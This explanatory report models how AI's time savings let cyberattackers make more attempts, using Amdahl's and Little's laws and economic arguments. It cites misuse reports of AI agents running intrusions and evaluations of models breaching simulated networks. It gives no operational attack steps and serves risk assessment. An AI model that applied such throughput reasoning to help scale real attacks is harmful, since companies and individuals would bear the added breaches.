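# How AI time savings let one attacker run more cyberattacks at once

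## Why saved time matters even when each attack is no likelier to succeed

Almost every cyberattack takes hours of someone's work, and an attacker has only so many hours in a year. AI now does part of that work. It may also make each attack more likely to succeed, but even if it doesn't, an attacker who works faster can launch more attacks and end up with more victims.

Suppose a criminal needs 100 hours of their own time to try to break into a company's network without AI, and 28 hours with it. The chance of getting in is one in five either way, so little has changed for that company. But the criminal now has 72 spare hours, enough to try two more companies and get more than halfway through a third. Each of those companies faces the same one-in-five chance of a break-in, which it would not have faced that month if the criminal had still been working on the first.

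This criminal is a *patient attacker*, someone with enough time to finish the attack without AI, so speed alone does not make any single attack possible. The example artificially holds the chance of success fixed so that any extra victims can only come from the saved hours. In many real attacks, the attacker has to exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shrink it further. An attacker who needs 100 hours may be ready only after the company has installed the fix, while one who needs 28 can still exploit the flaw. In such cases, working faster both makes each attack likelier to succeed and leaves time for more attacks, so the two effects are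 hard to separate.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI is contributing to increases in the speed and scale of attacks, but its effect on how often attacks happen remains unknown, partly because better detection could also raise the recorded number.

### Attempts, targets and campaigns

An *attempt* is one try, successful or not, by an attacker to reach a stated goal against one *target*, which can be an organisation, person or system. An actor's *throughput* is the number of attempts that the actor (a person, or a group working together) completes in a given period. The *throughput gain* is throughput with AI divided by throughput without it. The *per-attempt success rate*, p, is the share of attempts that reach the goal. In the example above, p stays at one in five and throughput goes up.

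A *campaign* is a set of attempts by one actor with a common purpose and shared tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, similarly distinguishes a campaign, which may have hundreds or thousands of targets, from an attack, which has one. One of its cases is the initial access broker, a criminal who steals logins and sells them to other criminals. The broker sends hundreds or thousands of people in one sector phishing emails, which trick the reader into giving up a password or opening harmful software. The report counts an attack as starting when someone clicks, because only then can the broker try to install software that steals passwords. Counting each email as an attempt would give the same campaign far more attempts and a far smaller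 chance that each one succeeds (p).

The broker researches the sector and prepares the malware once per campaign, but has to get past a machine's defences again for each target. If AI saves ten hours of preparation, the broker gains only those ten hours per campaign, whereas a saving of ten hours at each target is multiplied by the number of targets.

The NCSC's white paper *Common cyber attacks* (2016) divides an intrusion into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker looks for weaknesses, using anything from staff profiles on LinkedIn to scans of the network. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, for instance by emailing a harmful attachment. In the breach stage, the attacker uses the weakness to gain unauthorised access. In the "affect" stage, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying files, creating payments or shutting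 systems down. Security specialists also use finer divisions, such as Lockheed Martin's seven-stage chain and the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. One of these tactics is lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others on the same network.

AI can help at any of these stages, and how much human time it frees depends on who carries out the steps. With a chatbot, a person asks questions and acts on the answers. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that carries out a series of steps without a human instruction for each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes abuse of the company's Claude models across this range. Some actors used Claude as an engineering assistant for writing malware. Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while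 a person made each decision about targets. In the most automated cases, groups of agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision, though people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

An attack can last longer than the time the attacker spends on it. The 28 hours in the example count only the attacker's own work. The agents may run for much longer than that, and they can run at night.

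### Three ways in which AI helps an attacker

AI can let someone carry out an attack that they could not have done at all without it. In one study at the research organisation RAND, participants mostly struggled even with AI assistance, and the *uplift* (what AI adds to an attacker's performance) was not statistically significant. A later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that offensive capabilities were much more broadly available with the AI of April 2026 than with the language models of 2025, even to people without special expertise.

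AI can also make an attack more likely to succeed, for experienced attackers as much as for beginners. A more convincing phishing email gets more clicks, so the probability of success, p, rises even if the number of emails stays the same. And AI can let the same attacker make more attempts without improving the attack, as with the patient attacker.

The same tool may well have all of these effects at once, so they need separate names. Published schemes separate them only partly. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists "capability uplift", "throughput uplift" and new risks from autonomous systems. Capability uplift concerns skill and lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift covers both greater scale and greater speed. A higher chance of success has no separate label and falls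 under autonomous systems, which the researchers expect to make attacks more effective and harder to notice.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe an attack as requiring time, effort, knowledge and the ability to scale. Reducing the knowledge required lets newcomers join in, while reducing the time and effort frees up hours for people who already had the knowledge. Based on evidence from early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI was giving attackers greater speed, scale and throughput rather than any disruptive change. The models have improved a great deal since, as the RAND result suggests, so their judgement that AI had not brought disruptive change may no longer hold.

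Murray and colleagues define two terms as ratios. *Efficacy uplift* is the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the same probability without it. *Volume uplift* is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it, where the total is attempts per actor times the number of actors. They add *target uplift*, the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims, for which they have no simple equation.

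Volume uplift differs from one actor's throughput gain because it also counts new actors. Suppose ten groups each make four attempts a year, for a total of 40. If AI brings in thirty new groups that also make four attempts each, the total rises to 160. Volume uplift is four, although no group has become faster. If instead no newcomers arrive and the ten old groups each make sixteen attempts, the total and the volume uplift are the same, but every group has a throughput gain of four. Defenders face the same number of attacks either way, but a safeguard that keeps beginners away from capable models would prevent only the newcomers' 120 attempts and would do nothing about experienced groups that have sped up. SaferAI's models separate the number of actors from the attempts per actor per year, so a reader can look at the throughput gain by itself.

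Anthropic sorts uplift into speed, scale and depth, and tries to determine how an actor's use of AI changed each. An attacker can gain either speed or scale without the other. One who finishes the work in 28 hours instead of 100 has gained speed, but scale increases only if they use the saved hours to attack more targets. Depth is less clearly defined, since Anthropic writes of both a "deeper surface area" and depth of knowledge. Anthropic also warns against judging harm by how autonomous an operation was. It says that autonomy multiplies scale and speed, but that severity depends on many other factors, and it found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

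The NCSC's 2025 assessment is consistent with all three effects, though it uses none of these labels. The NCSC expected AI to make parts of an intrusion "more effective and efficient", and attacks to become more frequent and intense as a result. It also thought it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of actors access to intrusion capability.

### What a test of one attack leaves out

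Suppose an assessor tests how often the patient attacker can break into the company's network with no time limit, first without AI and then with it. The attacker gets in about one time in five in both cases, so the assessor records no uplift. That is correct for this one network, but the result leaves out the 72 hours because the test measures only whether the attacker eventually gets in.

Setting a time limit does not fix a test that only measures whether attacks succeed. If the attacker has only 40 hours, they might finish with AI but run out of time without it. AI would then seem to have made the attack possible, even if the attacker could have spent 100 hours and succeeded without it. To detect a throughput gain, the assessor has to record how many hours each attempt takes and consider what the attacker would do with the hours saved.

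The companies that build the most advanced models mostly set their danger thresholds by what an attacker can do, and seldom by how many attacks they can run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared its members' safety frameworks and found variations on two thresholds. One is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks. The other is whether an AI system can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. Neither threshold covers a skilled attacker who uses AI to save time, because someone who can already break in does not have limited expertise, and an attack that still takes 28 hours of human work is not autonomous. The Forum notes that the frameworks generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced actors, who may be the most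 capable of great harm.

OpenAI's "High" level comes closer, because it covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". (A *bottleneck* is the step or resource that limits throughput however fast the other steps become.) The Forum also leaves open how to treat uplift that accumulates across many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps one actor carry out one large attack. A single skilled actor who carries out many ordinary attacks fits neither description very well.

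Asking about single attacks still has some merit. These frameworks address severe or extreme risks, and a model that lets a beginner shut down a power station is worse than one that helps a competent thief get through a list of small firms faster. But small firms have relied on the thief's lack of time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with "trailing-edge" organisations whose defences lag behind, argues that the old limits on the number of attacks will recede as more actors become able to launch more attacks for less money. Many organisations that were not worth an attacker's time would then become viable targets. This is a forecast, but a test against one well-defended network would not reveal the risk to these organisations.

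### Many targets, or one target many times

An attacker can spend saved hours on new targets or on the same one. The patient attacker could use the 72 hours for two more full attempts on the first company. Throughput would rise as much as it would with new targets, since each retry counts as an attempt, but the attacker could still breach only one company.

Which of these an attacker chooses depends on their goal. The NCSC describes an un-targeted attack as one in which the attacker goes after as many devices, services or users as possible, without caring who the victims are. In a targeted attack, the attacker has a specific interest in one organisation or has been paid to attack it, and the groundwork may take months. A persistent attacker repeats stages, probing for a weakness that leads closer to the goal. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files will probably use its saved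 time for retries, whereas an extortion gang that will take money from anyone has good reason to move on to the next target.

In May 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported on models it had tested in small, undefended simulated company networks, where the model began with a foothold already inside. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a network named "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and one named "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. These figures measure how reliably the model gets through each network. A model that succeeds in six of ten attempts at one network would not necessarily get through six of ten different companies, because companies differ in their software, staff and luck, none of which varies between attempts at the same network.

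Repeated attempts against the same real organisation also tend to become less likely to work. If the first attack failed because the company has no weakness the attacker knows how to use, another try next week will probably fail for the same reason, and a security team that noticed the first try may have improved its defences. A new company at least offers a fresh chance. Saved time therefore leads to more victims mainly when the attacker tries many targets once or a few times each, because the number of victims can then grow with the number of attempts.

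## From hours saved to attempts and successful attacks

The number of attempts an attacker can make in a year is the hours they work divided by the hours each attempt takes. Suppose the patient attacker works 2,000 hours a year and, as before, spends 100 hours of their own time on each attempt. Let p now be 5% instead of 20%, since a low success rate makes the effect of extra attempts easier to see. Without AI, this attacker makes 20 attempts a year and can expect one success.

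Now suppose AI makes 80 of the 100 hours of work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so an attempt takes 28 hours. The original 20 attempts now take 560 hours, which leaves 1,440 hours for about 51 more. The attacker makes about 71 attempts a year and can expect 3.6 successes.

This assumes the attacker spends every saved hour on further attacks. An attacker who takes half of those hours off makes about 46 attempts and can expect 2.3 successes. The 8 hours must also include the time the attacker spends instructing the AI and checking its work. If a model takes a minute to write a program that would have taken the attacker ten hours, but the attacker needs an hour to test it, the speed-up is about tenfold.

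### Amdahl's law and the hours AI leaves alone

Let f be the share of the attacker's original hours that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds them up. If the original attempt takes one unit of time, the new one takes 1 − f for the part that AI leaves alone, plus f/s for the part it speeds up. The throughput gain is the old time divided by the new:

throughput gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

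In the example, f is 0.8 and s is 10, so the gain is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/(1 − f), which is five here. Even if the 80 hours fell to zero, each attempt would still take 20 hours, and the attacker could make no more than 100 a year.

This is Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) doubted that computers with many processors would be as fast as their designers hoped, because some of the work has to be done one step at a time. About 40% of the instructions in real workloads were for managing data. Amdahl thought special-purpose machines might cut this share in half but probably wouldn't cut it to a third of its size. That work alone would limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. The hours an attacker works without AI's help limit the number of attempts in the same way.

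| Share of hours AI speeds up (f) | Gain if twice as fast | Gain if 10 times as fast | Gain if 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Faster AI soon stops helping much. If the attacker uses AI for 80% of the hours, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up raises the gain only from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping the tenfold speed-up but using AI for 95% of the hours raises it to 6.9.

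Estimating f from reports of real attacks is hard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion. That figure is a share of the effort in an operation that already used AI, whereas f is a share of the hours that a person would have spent without it. An agent may try many things that a person would have skipped, which adds to the AI's share of the effort without saving anyone time. The reported figure therefore doesn't establish the five- to tenfold ceiling that an f of 80–90% would give.

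Some parts of an attack were already fast. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that AI is unlikely to make a network scan or a malware download much faster. It could speed up slower work, such as finding vulnerabilities or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). A scan that runs by itself for an hour takes almost none of the attacker's time, so it barely affects f. An attacker who spends months looking for new flaws probably has a larger f than one who buys ready-made tools and spends the day negotiating ransoms.

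Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a more powerful computer usually take on a bigger job in the same time rather than finish the same job sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories, three programs in which 0.4–0.8% of the work was sequential ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors when the problem size grew with the number of processors. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to about 110 to 200 times.

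Gustafson's speed-ups depend on the sequential part of a job staying the same size as the job grows. When an attacker takes on more targets, the unaided hours stay the same only if they go on preparation that serves many targets. Suppose 15 of the 20 unaided hours are preparation that the attacker can do once for every ten targets. Each attempt then takes 14.5 hours, made up of 1.5 hours of preparation, 5 other unaided hours and the 8 sped-up hours, which allows about 138 attempts a year. Without AI, sharing the preparation would cut each attempt to 86.5 hours and allow 23 attempts a year, so AI increases the number of attempts about sixfold. This exceeds the earlier ceiling of five because the unaided hours now make up less of each attempt, which raises f from 80% to about 92%.

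Amdahl's law suits an attacker who does everything alone, since an hour saved on one step can be spent on any other. In a gang, one member might find targets while another breaks in and a third negotiates ransoms. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) treats a chain like this as a set of stages, each with a maximum capacity, and defines throughput as the smallest of these capacities. If the gang can find 60 targets, attempt 20 break-ins and handle 30 negotiations a year, it can complete 20 attempts a year. If AI makes finding targets ten times faster, the gang still completes 20. If AI instead makes the break-ins ten times faster, and every break-in leads to a negotiation, the gang completes 30, because negotiation is now the bottleneck.

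Phetmanee proves that throughput rises only if every stage that ties for slowest gets faster, and that any stage AI cannot speed up caps the whole chain's throughput. These results follow from the definition of throughput, and Phetmanee did not test them on a real operation. A real gang could also move its idle target-finder to negotiations. Members who can do each other's jobs are more like the lone attacker, whose hours add up.

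### When agents work unattended

So far the attacker has had to be there for all the work. If agents can carry on alone, limits other than the attacker's working hours start to matter. The number of attempts in a year cannot exceed any of the following:

- the operator's hours divided by the supervision time, which is the human time an attempt still needs when agents do the rest
- the number of agents times the calendar time, divided by how long an attempt lasts
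- the budget divided by the cost per attempt
- the number of available targets, if the attacker tries each one once.

The smallest of these sets the limit. The table uses invented figures for an attacker who needs only 4 hours of supervision per attempt. (Measured durations and costs come later.)

| Limit | Calculation | Most attempts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | 2,000 hours ÷ 4 hours | 500 |
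| Agents | 5 agents × 8,760 hours ÷ 100 hours | 438 |
| Money | $60,000 ÷ $200 | 300 |
| Targets | 1,000 companies, tried once each | 1,000 |

This attacker runs out of money after 300 attempts. If the price of running the AI halves, the budget would cover 600 attempts, but the five agents can complete only 438. With ten agents, the attacker can make 500 attempts before running out of working hours. A tool that halves supervision time would not have raised the total at the start, when money was the limit, but now it raises the total to 600. To estimate how much a new model would increase the number of attacks, an assessor therefore needs to know which limit attackers currently face.

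The limit on agents follows from Little's law, a result in the mathematics of queues. For attacks it reads:

concurrency = start rate × duration

*Concurrency* is the average number of attempts under way at the same moment. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains the law with a supermarket. If 100 customers arrive each hour and each stays half an hour, there are 50 in the shop on average. The total time customers spend in the shop in a day equals the average number present times the opening hours, and it also equals the number of customers times their average stay. The average number present is therefore the number of arrivals per hour times the average stay in hours. The law is exact over any finite period, even if most customers arrive at lunchtime, as long as the count of arrivals includes anyone already inside at the start.

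If each agent handles one attempt at a time, an attacker cannot run more attempts at once than they have agents. If each attempt lasts 100 hours, five agents can start a new one every 20 hours on average, or 438 a year.

Higher throughput does not always mean more attempts at once. If each of the patient attacker's 20 attempts lasts 30 days, an average of 1.6 are under way at once. With AI, the attacker makes 71 attempts. If each now lasts 28% as long, or 8.4 days, the average stays at 1.6. But some delays don't depend on how fast the attacker works. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that attackers have to wait for someone to fall for a phishing attack and often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts. If attempts still last 30 days, an average of nearly six are under way at once.

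### How much supervision is left

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's argument to people who direct AI agents. The person has to specify what they want, check the results, correct errors and split the job into pieces, and Liang assumes that each of these grows in proportion to the amount of work. Under this assumption, a better agent reduces the human effort per unit of work, but doubling the work still doubles the effort. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that could correct many of its own mistakes cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 per unit of work. These results follow from Liang's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how much supervision real agents need.

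Checking takes time because small errors add up over a long task. In Liang's example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so less than 1% of the time. A person who steps in occasionally can correct the agent.

But an attacker can let some attempts fail. Suppose they have 2,000 hours, and supervising an attempt takes 20 hours and corrects every error the agent makes. They can make 100 attempts and, at a 5% success rate, expect 5 successes. If they stop correcting the agent and spend only 5 hours per attempt, they can make 400 attempts. If each attempt has 100 steps and the agent is 99% reliable at each, only 37% of attempts finish without an error, so p falls from 5% to about 1.8%. The expected number of successes still rises to 7.3, provided the attacker has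 enough agents, money and targets. A company that used agents to write its accounts could not accept errors so readily.

An attacker may also need to check less than Liang's model suggests. Liang thinks tasks with clear tests of correctness will be automated quickly, and a computer can check by itself whether a stolen password works. Liang also distinguishes decisions the agent can predict from novel ones that need human input. An attack that uses familiar methods on ordinary companies probably involves few novel decisions, so it could need much less supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, full automation would remove the bottleneck of human involvement. The attacker in the table would still have limited money, agents and targets.

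Research on robots offers another way to estimate the limit set by one person's attention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can operate at once. It is higher when robots can work longer without attention and need less of it each time. Similarly, an agent that needs 4 hours of supervision over a 100-hour attempt takes up 4% of a person's attention, so someone who never slept could keep 25 attempts going. Someone who works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours can keep an average of only 5.7 going at once. By Little's law, this is the same limit as 500 attempts a year. Even that may be too high, since *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, reports that older fan-out models give overly optimistic predictions, partly because they mix up what the robot can do with how the person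 behaves.

### Expected successes and the chance of at least one

If an attacker makes N attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is Np. If the outcomes are independent, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the patient attacker without AI, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%.

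| Attacker's own hours per attempt | Attempts a year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no AI) | 20 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 28 | 71 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 20 (the 80 hours cost nothing) | 100 | 5.0 | 99% |

The expected number of successful attacks rises with every attempt, while the chance of at least one success levels off as it approaches 100%. An extortion gang cares mainly about the expected number, because each victim may pay. A spy who needs to get into any one company in an industry cares more about the chance of at least one success, which rises a lot over the first 71 attempts and very little over the next 29.

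It may seem that attackers gain nothing if defenders use AI to speed up just as much. Lohn shows why this is wrong with a model in which an attacker has to get past several defences before anyone notices. The chance of getting past all of them is

p = e^(−λτn)

where n is the number of defences, τ is the time each one takes to overcome, and λ is the rate at which the defender detects intruders. With three defences, and with λτ equal to 1, p is 5%, as in the running example. If the attacker gets through each defence ten times faster and the defender detects intruders ten times faster, λτ is still 1 and p is still 5%. But as Lohn points out, faster attacks also leave time for more attempts. If attempts take a tenth of the time and nothing else holds the attacker back, there can be ten times as many, and ten times as many expected successes.

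In this model, p also rises if only the attacker speeds up. Halving τ while λ stays the same raises p from 5% to 22%. The patient attacker's 3.6 expected successes are therefore an underestimate if defenders do not keep pace.

### When targets stand or fall together

The 97% figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the attacker uses the same flaw against all 71 companies, with a 5% chance that it works against all of them and a 95% chance that it works against none. The expected number of breaches is still 3.6, but the chance of at least one is only 5%, the same as for a single attempt.

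Real cases probably fall in between. If the companies use seven software products, with about ten companies using each, and the attacker has a separate 5% chance of finding a working flaw in each product, the chance of at least one success is 30%. The expected number of successful attacks hardly changes. Each company's risk is 5% in every version of the example, but an insurer that covers all 71 would much rather have a few claims in most years than 71 in one year.

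Lohn makes a related point about repeated attempts on a single target. A worm or botnet (a network of hijacked machines) repeats the same technique, so its attempts typically all succeed or all fail. AI agents might be creative enough to vary their approach, in which case a defence that stopped one attempt would not necessarily stop the next. This variety would raise the chance of at least one success even if AI did not raise the number of attempts or the average success rate.

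An attacker can also learn from earlier attempts on the same target. Lohn considers an attacker who remembers how to get past each defence after doing it once. If there are three defences and the attacker has a 5% chance of getting past each, an attacker with no memory has to beat all three in the same attempt, which takes about 8,000 attempts on average. By Lohn's formula, one who learns needs about 57. But each attempt gives the defender a chance to notice, and Lohn assumes that a defender who notices will repair everything. If that chance is 5% per attempt, the attacker gets through all 57 undetected only about 5% of the time. The formula for independent attempts therefore can't be applied directly to extra attempts on one target if either the attacker or the defender learns from them.

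### How far the success rate can fall before the gain disappears

So far p has stayed at 5% as the number of attempts grew. It might fall, for instance because the attacker runs out of easy targets, and a later section considers the reasons. A fall to about 1.4% would cancel the benefit of the saved time, because the attacker would then expect one success from 71 attempts with AI, the same as from 20 attempts at 5% without it. At any rate above 1.4%, the attacker still expects more successes with AI. At 3%, for example, they can expect 2.1.

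If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success also returns to its old value of 64% when the success rate per attempt is about 1.4%. The break-even rate is always the original rate divided by the throughput gain, so with the full fivefold gain it would be 1%.

One actor's uplift in successful attacks, meaning the number with AI divided by the number without it, equals the throughput gain times the efficacy uplift. A throughput gain of 3.6 with an efficacy uplift of 0.5 still gives 1.8 times as many successes.

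Defenders can also lower p. In Lohn's model, if each company adds a fourth defence and λτ remains 1, p falls to 1.8% and the attacker can expect 1.3 successes from 71 attempts, slightly more than without AI. A fifth defence reduces the expected successes to about 0.5. Lohn concludes that a few extra defences can offset an enormous increase in attempts, because each new defence multiplies p by the same fraction. This works only if the defences are independent, since a second product that misses the same malware as the first adds little protection.

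### When some successes do more harm than others

The number of successful attacks doesn't measure how much harm they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore also multiplies by the harm each success causes. If that harm is the same every time, 3.6 times as many successes cause 3.6 times as much harm. But an attacker with more time may turn to smaller companies. Suppose the one success expected without AI would have cost its victim $500,000, while the 3.6 expected with AI would cost their victims $100,000 each. The expected harm then falls from $500,000 to about $360,000, even though there are more victims. It would stay at $500,000 if each success with AI cost about $140,000, or 28% of the cost per success without AI.

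Multiplying the average success rate by the average cost can overstate expected harm when the targets that are hardest to breach are also the most valuable. Suppose half of attempts are on large companies, where 2% succeed and each success costs $2 million, and half are on small ones, where 8% succeed and each success costs $100,000. The average success rate is 5% and the average cost across all the companies is $1.05 million, which gives an expected harm of $52,500 per attempt. But the expected harm is $40,000 for an attempt on a large company and $8,000 for one on a small company, so the correct average is $24,000. An assessor would have to calculate the total harm for each group separately and then add the two totals.

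More attempts also raise the chance of a rare, very large loss. Suppose 19 out of 20 successful attacks cause a $50,000 loss and the remaining one causes a $5 million loss. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the patient attacker causes at least one $5 million loss in a year is about 5% with 20 attempts and 16% with 71. In both cases, $5 million losses make up about 84% of the expected harm, although the attacker would not cause one in most years.

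## Why more attempts may bring diminishing returns

The patient attacker's 71 attempts a year depend on two assumptions: every saved hour goes into another attack, and the extra companies are as good to attack as the original ones. But a criminal who wants money has a reason to make another attempt only if

p × value > cost

Value is what a success brings the attacker. Cost includes the attacker's own time, valued at what they could earn doing something else. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research uses the same rule in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016): an attacker's average gain must exceed the cost. The average has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Herley says cost is the main limit on attackers. If attacks were free, spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

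Suppose the patient attacker values an hour at $50. Without AI, an attempt takes 100 hours and costs $5,000, so at a 5% success rate it is profitable only if a success brings in more than $100,000. With AI, suppose the attempt costs $1,400 for the 28 hours plus $100 to run the AI. A success then has to bring in only more than $30,000. Attacking a company that would pay a $50,000 ransom brings in an average of $2,500 per attempt, so the attacker loses an average of $2,500 without AI and makes $1,000 with it.

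How many more companies become worth attacking depends on how many small ones there are for each large one. If the number of companies worth at least a given amount doubles each time that amount is halved, about 3.3 times as many are now worth attacking. But an attacker with enough $500,000 targets to fill the year has no reason to spend 28 hours on a $50,000 one, unless the large companies are much harder to breach.

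The attacker might also work less. If each successful attack brings in $100,000, the attacker's average earnings rise from $50 an hour to $175 after paying for the AI. The higher pay is a good reason to keep working, but someone who wants only $100,000 a year could stop after about 570 hours. Even then, the total number of attacks could rise because $175 an hour would attract new attackers.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

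*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks into scalable and non-scalable ones. Reaching twice as many people with a scalable attack costs less than twice as much, and often hardly any more. In a non-scalable attack, the cost doubles because each person takes some effort. Herley's example of a scalable attack is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign broke even, an attacker who spent an hour at minimum wage on each victim could reach only 386 people for the same money.

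The targeted attacker has to make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. Personalised messages work better, but not nearly that much better. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalised ones, a 4.5-fold improvement. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims with far more to steal than average, and a way to identify them. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have even above-average wealth. Most people aren't worth individual effort, so they never face a targeted attack, even if their security is poor.

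*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of their dog. An attacker who learned the name could easily open that one account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker would make from the few accounts it opened.

Attackers also have trouble telling in advance which targets will be profitable. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. To achieve that, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. By comparison, in mammogram figures Herley cites, a positive result is about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to 28% of what it was, one success in about 71 attacks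 is enough, and the sign has to be only 140 times more common. That standard is still demanding, but more potential victims will meet it.

### Tailored attacks on many people

Herley's argument depends on attacks tailored to individual victims taking a lot of work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models will make such attacks easy. Until now, an attacker could put a lot of work into one bank or hit millions of people with the same crude attack. A language model can read each victim's files and adapt the attack to them, so an attacker could target millions of people individually.

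Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model could gather personal details from social media, such as a dog's name, and use them to guess passwords, though they did not test this. Mistakes wouldn't matter much. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value.

Personalising attacks still costs money when AI does it. Herley calculated that personalising the 350 million spam emails would pay only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a model processed about a million tokens (fragments of words) for $3. At that price, $0.00002 buys about seven tokens, which isn't enough to read anything about the recipient. Using AI to personalise attacks makes more sense when the expected return from each victim would cover a few dollars of computing but not an hour of a person's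 work.

The same reasoning applies to software. Carlini and colleagues give the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and working out how to use it. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have mostly left small programs alone. To see whether AI could change this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54. They checked these by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were severe.

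The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the time people spent checking. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack probably wouldn't be profitable yet. Companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 for reports of the same type of flaw, and a flaw in an obscure extension should be worth much less. But the researchers expected prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding passwords in emails.

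These results date from May 2025, when the researchers thought models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. *Offense at Scale* (2026), by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes rapid progress since then on tasks that used to require a specialist. Like *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, it predicts that cheaper attacks will reach small organisations, which have been fairly safe because expert intruders are few and have better targets. The prediction is still an economic argument, because Irregular gives no measurements of how many more small companies attackers have gone after.

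### Why there are not already twice as many attacks

The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* imagines 1,000 attacks of some type each week and considers why there aren't 2,000. Something must be holding attackers back. The Institute, which studies the effects of AI, distinguishes two kinds of limit. *Diminishing marginal returns* occur when a task gets harder the more an attacker does it, as when vulnerable companies become difficult to find. *Thermostatic effects* are reactions to the overall volume of attacks, such as police investigations or better security.

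Suppose an attack costs $5,000, and attackers stop at 1,000 a week because the next one would bring in slightly less than that on average. If AI cuts the cost to 28% of its original level, or $1,400, attackers will add attacks until the expected gain from the next one falls to $1,400. How many they add depends on how strong these limits are.

| When the number of attacks doubles, the expected gain from one more falls to | New number of attacks a week |
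|---|---|
| one half | about 3,570 |
| one quarter | about 1,890 |
| one sixteenth | about 1,370 |

The same time saving could more than triple the number of attacks or raise it by little more than a third. These figures are invented, and how quickly gains really fall probably varies a lot between types of attack.

The Institute concludes that an advance in AI will greatly increase the number of attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, it helps attackers more than defenders, and no important thermostatic effects counteract it. It expects little growth in attacks that knock a website offline by flooding its network with generic traffic, since these depend on a supply of easily hijacked machines and unprotected victims. It expects more growth in attacks that imitate real visitors to a particular website, because AI could adapt them to each site. It also expects more scams that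 require long conversations with many victims.

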